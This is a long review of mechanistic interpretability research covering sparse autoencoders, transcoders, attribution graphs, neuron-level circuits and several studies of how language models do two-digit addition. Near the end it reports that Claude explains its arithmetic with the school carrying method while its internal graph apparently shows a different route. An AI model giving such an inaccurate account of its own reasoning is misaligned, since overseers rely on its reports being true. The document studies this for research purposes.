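The hypothesis that every step carries the whole input passes causal scrubbing because it treats no two different inputs as equivalent, so the test never replaces anything. Invented steps can pass both tests that check only the output. Local consistency detects them, but it can miss a duplicate mechanism because one copy is enough to explain the output.

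Jenner and colleagues point out that combining the tests would be stricter but might not always be better. For example, if a network computes the same result twice, it isn't obvious that an explanation of its ordinary behaviour has to mention both copies.

### Comparing circuits across networks

GPT-2 medium appears to use the same indirect-object circuit as GPT-2 small, while Pythia models of several sizes share a different one. GPT-2's circuit therefore does not explain how language models in general do this task.

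Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to check whether two networks share an algorithm without first working out what it is. They create variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. Then they check whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or those of the other network. If both networks use the same algorithm, the two outcomes should be equally common, and the pair scores 1. If a network is always closer to its own variant, the pair scores 0.

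They calibrated the method on 600 small transformers that implemented six known algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different algorithms averaged 0.43 when both sorted the list and 0.01 when one sorted and the other counted.

On the indirect-object task, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but 0.13 between families. This agrees with the earlier circuit studies, although two pairs of models from different families were unexpectedly similar. The evidence is only partly independent, because Sun and Toneva used those studies' circuits to decide which components they could alter.

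If the method works on other tasks, researchers could explain a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one that passes the comparison. Sun and Toneva suggest that an account of Pythia-160m would be enough for the 2.8-billion-parameter version on this task. But He and colleagues found that the number of heads needed to carry the answer ranged from one to five across ten training runs of Pythia-160m. We would have to check that those runs share an algorithm before treating one of them as representative of the whole family.

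## Choosing the units: neurons, learned features and attribution graphs

The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small consists of attention heads and leaves the neuron layers unexplained. Adding each layer of neurons as a single component wouldn't help much, because a component of that size plays many unrelated roles in different texts, as Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Circuit Tracing*. An explanation can only mention the units the researcher has chosen. With heads as units, we can say that a head copies a name from one position to another, but to say that a model first works out that Dallas is in Texas, we need a unit that stands for Texas.

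### Neurons with several jobs and the superposition hypothesis

Many individual neurons respond to several things, which makes them harder to use as units of explanation. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The most famous example, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. For several years the leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network with more features than neurons stores the features along overlapping directions.

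We can store three features in two numbers by giving them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. We store several features at once by adding their directions, and the sum is the activation. We then read a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction and replacing a negative result with zero.

| Active features | Stored activation | Readings of the three features |
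|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| Second | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme works perfectly when one feature is active, halves the readings when two are active, and fails when all three are. It therefore suits features that rarely occur together. The first number changes with all three features and the second changes with two of them, so neither number represents a single feature.

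With more features, the directions have to be closer together. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a way to store five concepts in two neurons, in which "dog" and "heart" together might look like "apple". Activations in language models have thousands of entries, so there is room for far more directions than dimensions, with little overlap between any two directions. If models use this room, researchers have to find the directions before they can name the features.

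### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that encodes an activation $h$ as a list of feature strengths, then decodes the list:

$f = r\left(W_{enc}(h - b) + c\right), \quad \hat{h} = W_{dec}f + b$

As before, $r$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The list $f$ is much longer than $h$, and each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of one feature. The vectors $b$ and $c$ are learned offsets. In the simplest version, training minimises

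$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active features, which pushes most entries of $f$ to zero. The columns of $W_{dec}$ have a fixed length, since otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the entries of $f$ and lengthening the columns to compensate. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction.

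Suppose an SAE has learned the three directions above and uses them for both encoding and decoding, with offsets of zero. It reconstructs (1, 0) exactly from one feature. When the first two features are active, the activation is (0.5, 0.87). The SAE encodes this as strengths of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and decodes them as (0.25, 0.43), which is only half of the original activation.

Training produces features without labels. To label one, researchers look at the texts that activate it most strongly, a sample of texts that activate it weakly, and the output tokens it promotes. The easiest features to label respond to a particular token or promote one. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, so researchers also look at which other features they connect to. Ameisen and colleagues started with automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable. Human labels still leave things out.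 For example, one feature that they grouped under "Michael Jordan" responded more strongly to the word "synergy". Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) note in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that SAEs can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, so a plausible label is also weak evidence by itself.

### Transcoders and the replacement model

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a model, but a circuit also includes the steps from one point to the next. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an SAE feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so tracing features through a neuron layer produces circuits too large to study.

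A transcoder receives the same input as a layer of neurons and learns to predict the layer's output using a small number of active features. These features then replace the neurons in the circuit.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's neurons and of every later layer's:

$a^{l} = J\left(W_{enc}^{l}h^{l}\right), \quad \hat{y}^{l} = \sum_{k=1}^{l} W_{dec}^{k \to l}a^{k}$

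Here $h^l$ is the residual stream that layer $l$ reads, $a^l$ holds the strengths of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^l$ is the predicted output of the layer's neurons. The function $J$ sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training again balances reconstruction error against a penalty on active features.

The researchers trained such transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The largest Haiku transcoder had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the research model's largest transcoder.

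Replacing the neurons' output with the transcoder's gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded the easiest cases, using only prompts for which the original predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a replacement that disagrees with the original on half of these prompts can't be used in its place.

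To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, record the difference between each neuron layer's real output and the transcoder's prediction, and add that difference back as a constant. They also freeze the attention weights and layer-normalisation scaling factors at their values from the original run. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original for that prompt. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

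### What an attribution graph contains

An attribution graph is a map of the corrected model's computation on one prompt. It has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the likely output tokens and the errors, meaning the corrections that the researchers added back. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the strength

$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation. The weight $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every direct route between the two, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Routes through other features appear in the graph as chains of edges.

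If we freeze attention and normalisation, everything between one feature and the next is linear, so the edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold. If a feature has incoming edges of 1.5, 0.8 and −0.3, its input is 2, and the first source contributed most.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten while reducing the share of the behaviour explained by 20%. Then they group similar features by hand. For example, in a prompt about the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to "digital" in different cases and contexts. These could be grouped because the model was completing an acronym and needed only the word's first letter.

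### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out the state first and then find the capital, or it might have memorised the connection between Dallas and Austin. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) find evidence of both.

In the graph, features for "Dallas" promote features for "Texas". Features for the word "capital" promote a group that the researchers labelled "say a capital". These two paths meet at "say Austin", which promotes the answer. The graph also contains a path that skips the Texas step.

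Since the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it by suppressing groups of features in Claude itself, setting them to a negative multiple of their normal values. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and Claude named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but not "Texas". Suppressing "say a capital" led Claude to give completions that were not capitals.

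They then ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". We would expect this answer if Claude goes from city to state to capital, but not if it only looks up Austin from Dallas.

This resembles an interchange intervention on a variable for the state, but it is a looser test because the researchers could choose how strongly to activate the new features. Swaps that replaced Texas with somewhere other than a US state sometimes needed stronger activation. The experiment shows that Claude can use a representation of the state to find the capital. It doesn't measure how much of the original answer came from this path and how much from the shortcut.

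### How well the graphs match the original model

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more generally by ablating one feature in the original model and measuring how much another changed. The rank correlation between this effect and the influence estimated from the graph was 0.72. When they made the same changes in the corrected replacement model and the original, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A single connection in a graph is therefore more trustworthy than a long chain of connections.

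The method guarantees some results that seem to confirm an attribution graph. When researchers alter a feature over a range of layers, they hold the other neuron outputs in that range fixed, so the effects within that range have to agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's answers as the most important check.

Error nodes also limit the graphs. They have no incoming edges, so the computation can't be traced back past them towards the prompt. In one representative graph, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt's tokens. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the figure was 37%.

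Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples, which also include rhyming and addition, come from this successful quarter. Even in these cases, they say, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### Attention that the graphs take for granted

An attribution graph shows what information the attention heads moved, but not why they moved it from one position rather than another. For the Dursley prompt, it could show that a head copied "urs" to the final position, but not how the head's query matched the key at "urs", which is the main thing to explain about an induction head.

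The acronym prompt shows the same gap. The 18-layer research model has to continue "(N" with "DAG", but the word "National" has very little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by changing where the heads attend. Their interventions also freeze the attention weights, so they can't confirm this.

Cross-layer features can also hide steps that the model performs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer revealed a chain of seven Copenhagen features in successive layers. The cross-layer version replaced them all with features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it can't show Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening one another from layer to layer, which may happen in the real model.

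### Features that split, absorb one another or change between runs

The three "digital" features are an example of feature splitting, in which an SAE or transcoder represents one concept with several narrower features. Splitting can be harmless if researchers regroup the features, but the grouping depends on their judgement. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that worked in every case.

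Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a model stores "begins with S" along (1, 0) and "is the word *short*" along (0, 1), so the activation for "short" is (1, 1). An SAE with a feature for each direction would incur a sparsity penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 for this word. If its second feature instead pointed along (0.71, 0.71), that feature alone could reconstruct "short" equally well with a strength of 1.41, which lowers the penalty. But the first feature would no longer activate on "short". Someone who labelled it "begins with S" would be right about most other words, but might conclude that the model doesn't represent the first letter of "short".

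Both problems arise because the training objective rewards short descriptions, which need not match the units the model computes with. Barez and colleagues also list instability as a known failure of SAEs, meaning that retraining from a different random seed can give different features. When that happens, we need further evidence before treating any one set as the list of the model's concepts.

The part of the activation that an SAE misses can matter a great deal. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a single layer usually made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. A circuit would need SAEs in several layers, which could make the predictions even worse. Researchers often reported the rise in loss on a scale that made it look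 small.

Despite these problems, SAEs are still in use, and in June 2026 Anthropic described them as a valuable tool for studying transcripts of concerning behaviour. They are hard to use in practice because even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. One remedy is to average the residual stream over a whole turn and train the SAE on the averages. In one example, a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest features of an ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature of the averaged version was about incorrect answers to number puzzles. The averaged features were worse for identifying one turn among ten (74% against 95%), but a judge model rated them the better full description of a turn 77% of the time.

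### The return to neurons in 2026

If learned features have these faults, neurons may be worth reconsidering. They require no extra training and leave no reconstruction error, but people may not be able to understand them.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared circuits made of neurons with circuits made of SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". The researchers ranked units by their estimated effect on the choice, kept the top ones and replaced the activations of the rest with their averages.

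Arora and colleagues attribute the poor reputation of neuron circuits to two choices in earlier work. First, researchers had often used the entries of a neuron layer's output after the model has projected it back to the size of the residual stream, which mixes all the neurons together. Using the neurons' own values gave circuits about 100 times smaller. The second choice was how to estimate effects. Arora and colleagues replaced the nonlinear steps with linear approximations and calculated a single gradient, instead of averaging gradients at ten points between two inputs. This removed the remaining difference from SAEs. About 200 neurons then reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly, and ablating them removed nearly all of it. About 100 were enough to control the model's behaviour.

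They also repeated the capital-city study in the chat version of the same model. Small groups of neurons represented steps such as going from a city to its state, and steering them changed the answer. So the evidence for an intermediate step does not depend on a transcoder.

Ameisen and colleagues had judged neurons less favourably the year before, when transcoders outperformed neurons on every measure they tried. But they had selected neurons by their activity, whereas Arora and colleagues selected them by their effect on one behaviour. Finding a sparse circuit for verb agreement doesn't establish whether most neurons have a meaning a person could describe.

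Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, makes that stronger claim. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. A project Cammarata began at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

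On this account, many neurons look polysemantic because they start by detecting one thing and extend to related things during training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata also withdraws a well-known piece of evidence for superposition from *Zoom In*, which Cammarata co-wrote. The image model in that study appeared to store a car feature across neurons that detect dogs, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination of neurons.

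As Cammarata acknowledges, the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what qualifies as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and a stricter judge might count these as separate jobs.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives measurements that depend less on such judgements. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero increased the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons, and a judge model used these to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That comparison is fairly easy. A more impressive result is that the descriptions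 also helped to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

In the Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look at what neurons contribute as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active in prompts about a password-cracking tool and about the author of a Gospel. It promotes "John" in both, for John the Ripper and the apostle, which connects two topics that otherwise seem unrelated. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Its contribution also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related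 to the fact.

Shone and Dunlap translate a neuron's contribution into words using the Jacobian lens, which averages, across many texts, how small changes at one layer affect later layers. The 1% figure is only as reliable as this lens. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that some text positions add a lot of noise to the average, and introduced a version that leaves most of them out. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap also found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

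### What the sceptics measured

The sparsity figures from Goodfire come from one model. A pseudonymous author, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models by asking how many neurons each has to keep at every token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In the ordinary models, those without experts, larger versions needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number:

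| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. Goodfire's model looked sparser partly because Tigges and colleagues had excluded from the pruning its shared expert, which processes every token. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them, not the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues had kept.

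These numbers are consistent with the 200-neuron circuit for verb agreement, because that circuit preserves one choice between two verb forms, while the neurons in the table preserve nearly all of the model's predictions. The numbers still show how long a full explanation of even one token might be. They aren't a test of Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to examine separately.

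In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, another pseudonymous critic, testingthewaters (2026), asks which texts Goodfire used. Interpretability is most valuable when a model does something unexpected, so the critic wants the neuron descriptions tested on jailbreaks, gibberish, tokens that make models malfunction, and patterns the model must learn from the prompt. A description that works on ordinary text may fail on these.

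### Where superposition may remain

Even if most neurons are readable, models may still use superposition in the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this division. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. A model with 32 layers, each with four times as many neurons as the stream has entries, has 128 neurons for every entry, all adding their results to the same stream.

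This also makes it harder to read circuits directly from the weights. We can calculate the connection between two features in different layers as the dot product of the direction one writes and the direction the other reads. With so many directions in a small space, few of these products will be exactly zero. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that the problem would persist even if researchers had a perfect set of features. Some strong connections would join features that are never active together, so they would be irrelevant to what the model does. For instance, when Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature for naming games, many led to features with no clear relation to games. Weighting the connections by how often the features were active together made the list much easier to interpret.

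The same reasoning applies to connections between neurons. Using neurons as units avoids the errors of a learned dictionary, but researchers still need activations from real texts to find out which connections matter. They also need a way to describe what attention heads read from the residual stream, which has no neurons to label.

### Models trained to be easier to read

Another approach is to train a model whose own units are easier to follow. OpenAI trained weight-sparse transformers, in which most weights are forced to be zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. A sparse model is less capable than an ordinary model with the same number of neurons because it has far fewer weights to use for prediction. An explanation of the sparse model also may not apply to the more capable models that people use.

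Some changes may make networks easier to interpret without this drawback. InceptionV1, an older image model, had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements meant to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. By Cammarata's count, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret.

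## Two-digit addition explained by all three methods

Researchers have applied all three methods to two-digit addition, often in closely related models. In their 2026 paper on parasite features, Sutter and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B gets 99.1% of these sums right when the prompt has the form "The sum of 27 and 64 is". *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports 98.0% with a different prompt.

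### Four algorithms with the same answers

At least four algorithms would produce this record:

| Algorithm | How it gets 27 + 64 = 91 |
|---|---|
| Carrying | 7 + 4 = 11, so write 1 and carry 1; then 2 + 6 + 1 = 9 |
| Lookup | Recall the stored answer to this sum, one of 10,000 for numbers from 0 to 99 |
| Magnitude and last digit | The total is about 90 and ends in 1 |
| Rotation | Turn 27 and 64 into angles on a dial with 100 marks, add the angles and read off 91 |

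Errors can help distinguish the algorithms, but Llama makes few errors on sums this easy. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, therefore tested the earlier Llama 3 8B on sums of seven numbers. Most of its wrong answers missed by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. When the right answer was 833, for example, the model was more likely to answer 823 than 834. A model that stored only a slightly noisy total would be more likely to answer 834. Memorisation can't explain the model's successes on these sums, because there are around $10^{14}$ such problems and it solved about half, though it could still have memorised the 10,000 sums of two numbers.

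### Reading digits from activations

Levy and Geva then looked for the digits inside the model. They placed the ten possible values $t$ of a digit around a circle, at the points

$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi t}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{10}\right)$

and trained a linear probe for each digit to map an activation to the right point. They used 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 for training and another 200 for testing. Averaged over all but the earliest layers, the probes recovered every digit of 91% of the numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Probes for most other bases got no more than about 20% right, and a probe that placed the whole number on one large circle got less than 1%.

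The result is more surprising for Llama than for Mistral. Mistral's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, but Llama's has a single token for each number up to 999, so nothing in the token for 375 shows that it contains a 7.

To test whether Llama uses this encoding, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375+0=" and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle. Moving the 7 should turn it into a 2 and change the answer to 325. The model gave exactly the intended number 10% of the time when they moved the tens digit and 15% when they moved either of the others, and it came close about half the time. Replacing the number at random would succeed 0.1% of the time, so the circles affect the answer. But the model may also encode numbers in other ways, or may have copied some of the information elsewhere before the edit at layer 3.

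These probes describe the numbers that go into a sum, and all four algorithms could start from those numbers. Probes for the answer better indicate where the addition happens. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) trained probes to choose among 1,000 possible answers at every layer and token of Llama 3 8B. They succeeded only at the last token, and only from layer 16 onwards.

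A more direct approach is to probe for the carry. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses separate linear probes for the carry entering each column, the carry leaving it and the digit written there. But any model that stores both numbers has enough information to work out whether their last digits add up to 10 or more.

### Swapping the carried one

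Causal abstraction can test whether the model uses a carry. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), published in 2025, proposes an algorithm that adds the ones digits, adds the tens digits, and sets a carry variable to 1 if the ones digits add up to more than 9. The carry then raises the tens digit of the answer by one.

For example, the base could be 27 + 64 and the source 18 + 11. The base has a carry, since 7 + 4 = 11, but the source doesn't, since 8 + 1 = 9. If we copy the source's carry value of 0 into the base and leave everything else unchanged, the algorithm gives 81 instead of 91.

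In Llama 3.1 8B, no rotation aligned well with the carry variable. Sutter and colleagues then tried the slightly more flexible kind of map from their gender experiment, which linearly stretches two coordinates. They trained it on 34,400 pairs of sums, making the swaps at the last token, and tested it on 1,000 other pairs. The swaps worked well, with the best results at layer 20.

Three further results suggest that the map had found a parasite feature, which reads the carry along one direction and changes the answer along an unrelated direction. Without these results, a researcher could easily have concluded that Llama carries the one but stores the carry in a form that a rotation can't isolate.

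First, Sutter and colleagues removed both coordinates from the activations. Llama's accuracy on the sums fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. A model that always assumed there was no carry would get about 45% of sums wrong, because 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits produce one.

They also trained the same kind of map to change the answer by other amounts when the carry changed. It worked for every amount from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy. Carrying can't change an answer by 3, but the map succeeded with 3 too, so its success with 10 is not good evidence of carrying.

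Finally, the plane formed by the two coordinates looked like the one for the gender parasite. Sums with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. A linear probe could therefore read the carry at this layer, even though removing the plane hardly affected the model's arithmetic.

The ablation result is strong evidence but not proof, because other components may have made up for the loss. These experiments also don't rule out a carry that Llama encodes nonlinearly, but they show that the successful swaps give us no good reason to believe in one.

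### A better-supported variable: the total

Causal abstraction had more success with a simpler algorithm, which takes two numbers and stores their total. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) used distributed alignment search to look for the two numbers and the total in Llama 3.1 8B. It studied ordinary sums such as "6+8=" and questions such as "What month is six months after August?"

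In the month questions, the researchers could swap either input with over 95% accuracy just before the neurons of layer 18. Just after those neurons, accuracy for swaps of the input month was about 80 points lower, while swaps of the answer almost always succeeded. Ordinary sums showed a similar pattern, so the neurons in this layer seem to combine the inputs.

Feucht and colleagues then searched layer 18 for neurons that write mainly to the subspace containing the total, and found 28, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer. Zeroing these neurons cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the others in the layer cut it only to 86%. The total therefore passes the kind of ablation test that the carry failed.

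The same variable also worked when copied between tasks. Copying the total from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make Llama answer "February", which is month 14 if the count continues past December. Copying in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, tended to make it answer 14, though it sometimes answered 114 instead. Counting the 114-type answers as correct, copying from month questions produced the predicted number over 60% of the time.

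These experiments show where Llama holds the total, but an algorithm whose only step is "add the two numbers" can't explain how Llama adds them. To explain that, we have to look at what the model's components compute.

### Many rules in many neurons

Nikankin and colleagues first identified a circuit for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in Llama 3 8B by patching each attention head and neuron layer, using 100 prompts per operation that the model had answered correctly. A few heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last token, where the neurons from layer 16 onwards produce the answer. The circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96. This score compares the logit of the right answer with the highest logit of any answer, so it can stay high even when a wrong answer has a slightly higher logit.

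About 200 neurons in each of these later layers were enough for each operation. To find out what each neuron did, the researchers plotted its activity for every pair of numbers. Many neurons followed simple rules. In subtraction, for example, one was most active when the answer was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to a number's remainder after division, such as whether it was even. An automated procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule.

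Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". Each rule raises the scores of some numbers, and the right answer usually ends up with the highest score, although no single rule is enough to produce it. For 27 + 64, one neuron might raise the scores of totals between 80 and 100, and another might raise the scores of odd totals.

If this is right, removing the neurons for a rule should reduce accuracy most on the sums that the rule covers. On average it did, lowering accuracy on those sums by 29 points from about 95%. The researchers attribute the remaining accuracy to the other rules that apply to each sum. They also compared 50 right answers with 50 wrong ones. More rule neurons applied when the model was wrong, but their combined support for the correct number was slightly weaker. The model's errors therefore seem to come from weak or unreliable rules rather than missing ones.

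One weakness is that people chose the list of rules. A neuron can match one of them and still be part of a more regular pattern that is visible only across many neurons.

### A helix and a clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for such a pattern, mainly in GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion parameters that answers 80.5% of these sums correctly. They proposed that the model encodes a number $a$ with nine values: $a$ itself, and

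$\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}, \quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$

Each pair places the number on a circle that repeats every $T$ steps. A circle and the straight line for $a$ together form a helix. The circle with period 10 records the last digit, and the one with period 100 roughly where the number lies between 0 and 99.

To add two numbers, the model can add their angles. On the circle with period 10, 27 is at 252 degrees and 64 is at 144 degrees. Their sum is 396 degrees, a full turn plus 36 degrees, which is the position for a last digit of 1. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 97.2 and 230.4 degrees, and their sum of 327.6 degrees is the position of 91. This is the clock algorithm, which other researchers had found in small networks trained on modular addition.

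The evidence for the helix is good. Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum, then patched in either the original number's real activation or the helix's approximation of it. The real activation raised the logit of the original answer by 8.34, the helix by 7.21, and a polynomial with the same number of terms by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula cannot fit just any arrangement of the numbers.

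They also worked out the main steps in GPT-J. A small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, moves both numbers to the last token. Neurons in layers 14–18 build a helix that represents the total, and later layers turn that helix into an answer. About 1% of the neurons were enough to answer 80% of the prompts.

The clock algorithm has to multiply values from the two numbers, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate that multiplication. We therefore have better evidence for the helices before and after the addition than for the clock algorithm that is supposed to connect them. The helix for the total also fitted Llama 3.1 8B less well, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm.

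Their analysis of GPT-J's errors also counts against carrying. Of the wrong numbers it gave, 46% were 10 too low and 28% were 10 too high. If GPT-J were forgetting to carry, answers that are 10 too low should be more common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, but they were not. *The Shape of Addition* (2026), which studies models as they write out a sum digit by digit, does treat a digit that is one too low as a forgotten carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead attribute GPT-J's errors to its final layers, whose scores rise and fall with a period of 10 and so also favour numbers 10 above and below the right answer.

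### Two paths in Claude, and Claude's explanation

Ameisen and colleagues made an attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed "calc: 36+59=". To label the features, they plotted each one's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A feature for a particular total appears as a diagonal line, and one for a pair of last digits appears as a grid of dots.

The graph shows two main paths. In one, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 promote features for a total of around 92. In the other, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 promotes totals ending in 5. Together the paths give 95, the total near 92 that ends in 5, and neither path needs to carry the one.

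Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when a user asks Claude how it got 95, its explanation instead follows the method taught in school of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own internal method for doing sums.

The model's explanation describes a correct way to add 36 and 59, so checking it for mathematical errors wouldn't reveal its mismatch with the attribution graph. The graph is incomplete evidence against the explanation, because it leaves out part of the computation, which could include a carry. But the graph shows how the model could reach 95 without carrying, whereas the model's explanation comes with no evidence about its internal process.

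### Where the accounts agree and conflict

None of these studies found good evidence of carrying in a large pretrained model. They also agree that the models combine several kinds of partial information, including the last digit and the approximate size of the total.

Some of the differences are only in description. The circle with period 10 is the same as Levy and Geva's circle for the last digit. Their circle for the tens digit is close to the one with period 100, since rounding a number down to the nearest ten moves it by less than 36 degrees on that circle. Claude's two paths also resemble the circles, because one handles the last digit and the other the approximate size.

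The sharpest disagreement is about whether there is an algorithm at all. Nikankin and colleagues describe a collection of unrelated rules, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a single calculation. The 28 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B suggest how both could be partly right. Feucht and colleagues found that they fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A neuron that responds to odd totals looks like a simple rule on its own, but the neurons in each group write to the same plane. In the example they plotted, 18 + 4, the contributions added up to an arrow pointing towards the right total on that group's circle. We wouldn't expect unrelated rules to line up this way. The circles also make sense of the answer 114, because 14 and 114 have the same position on all of them.

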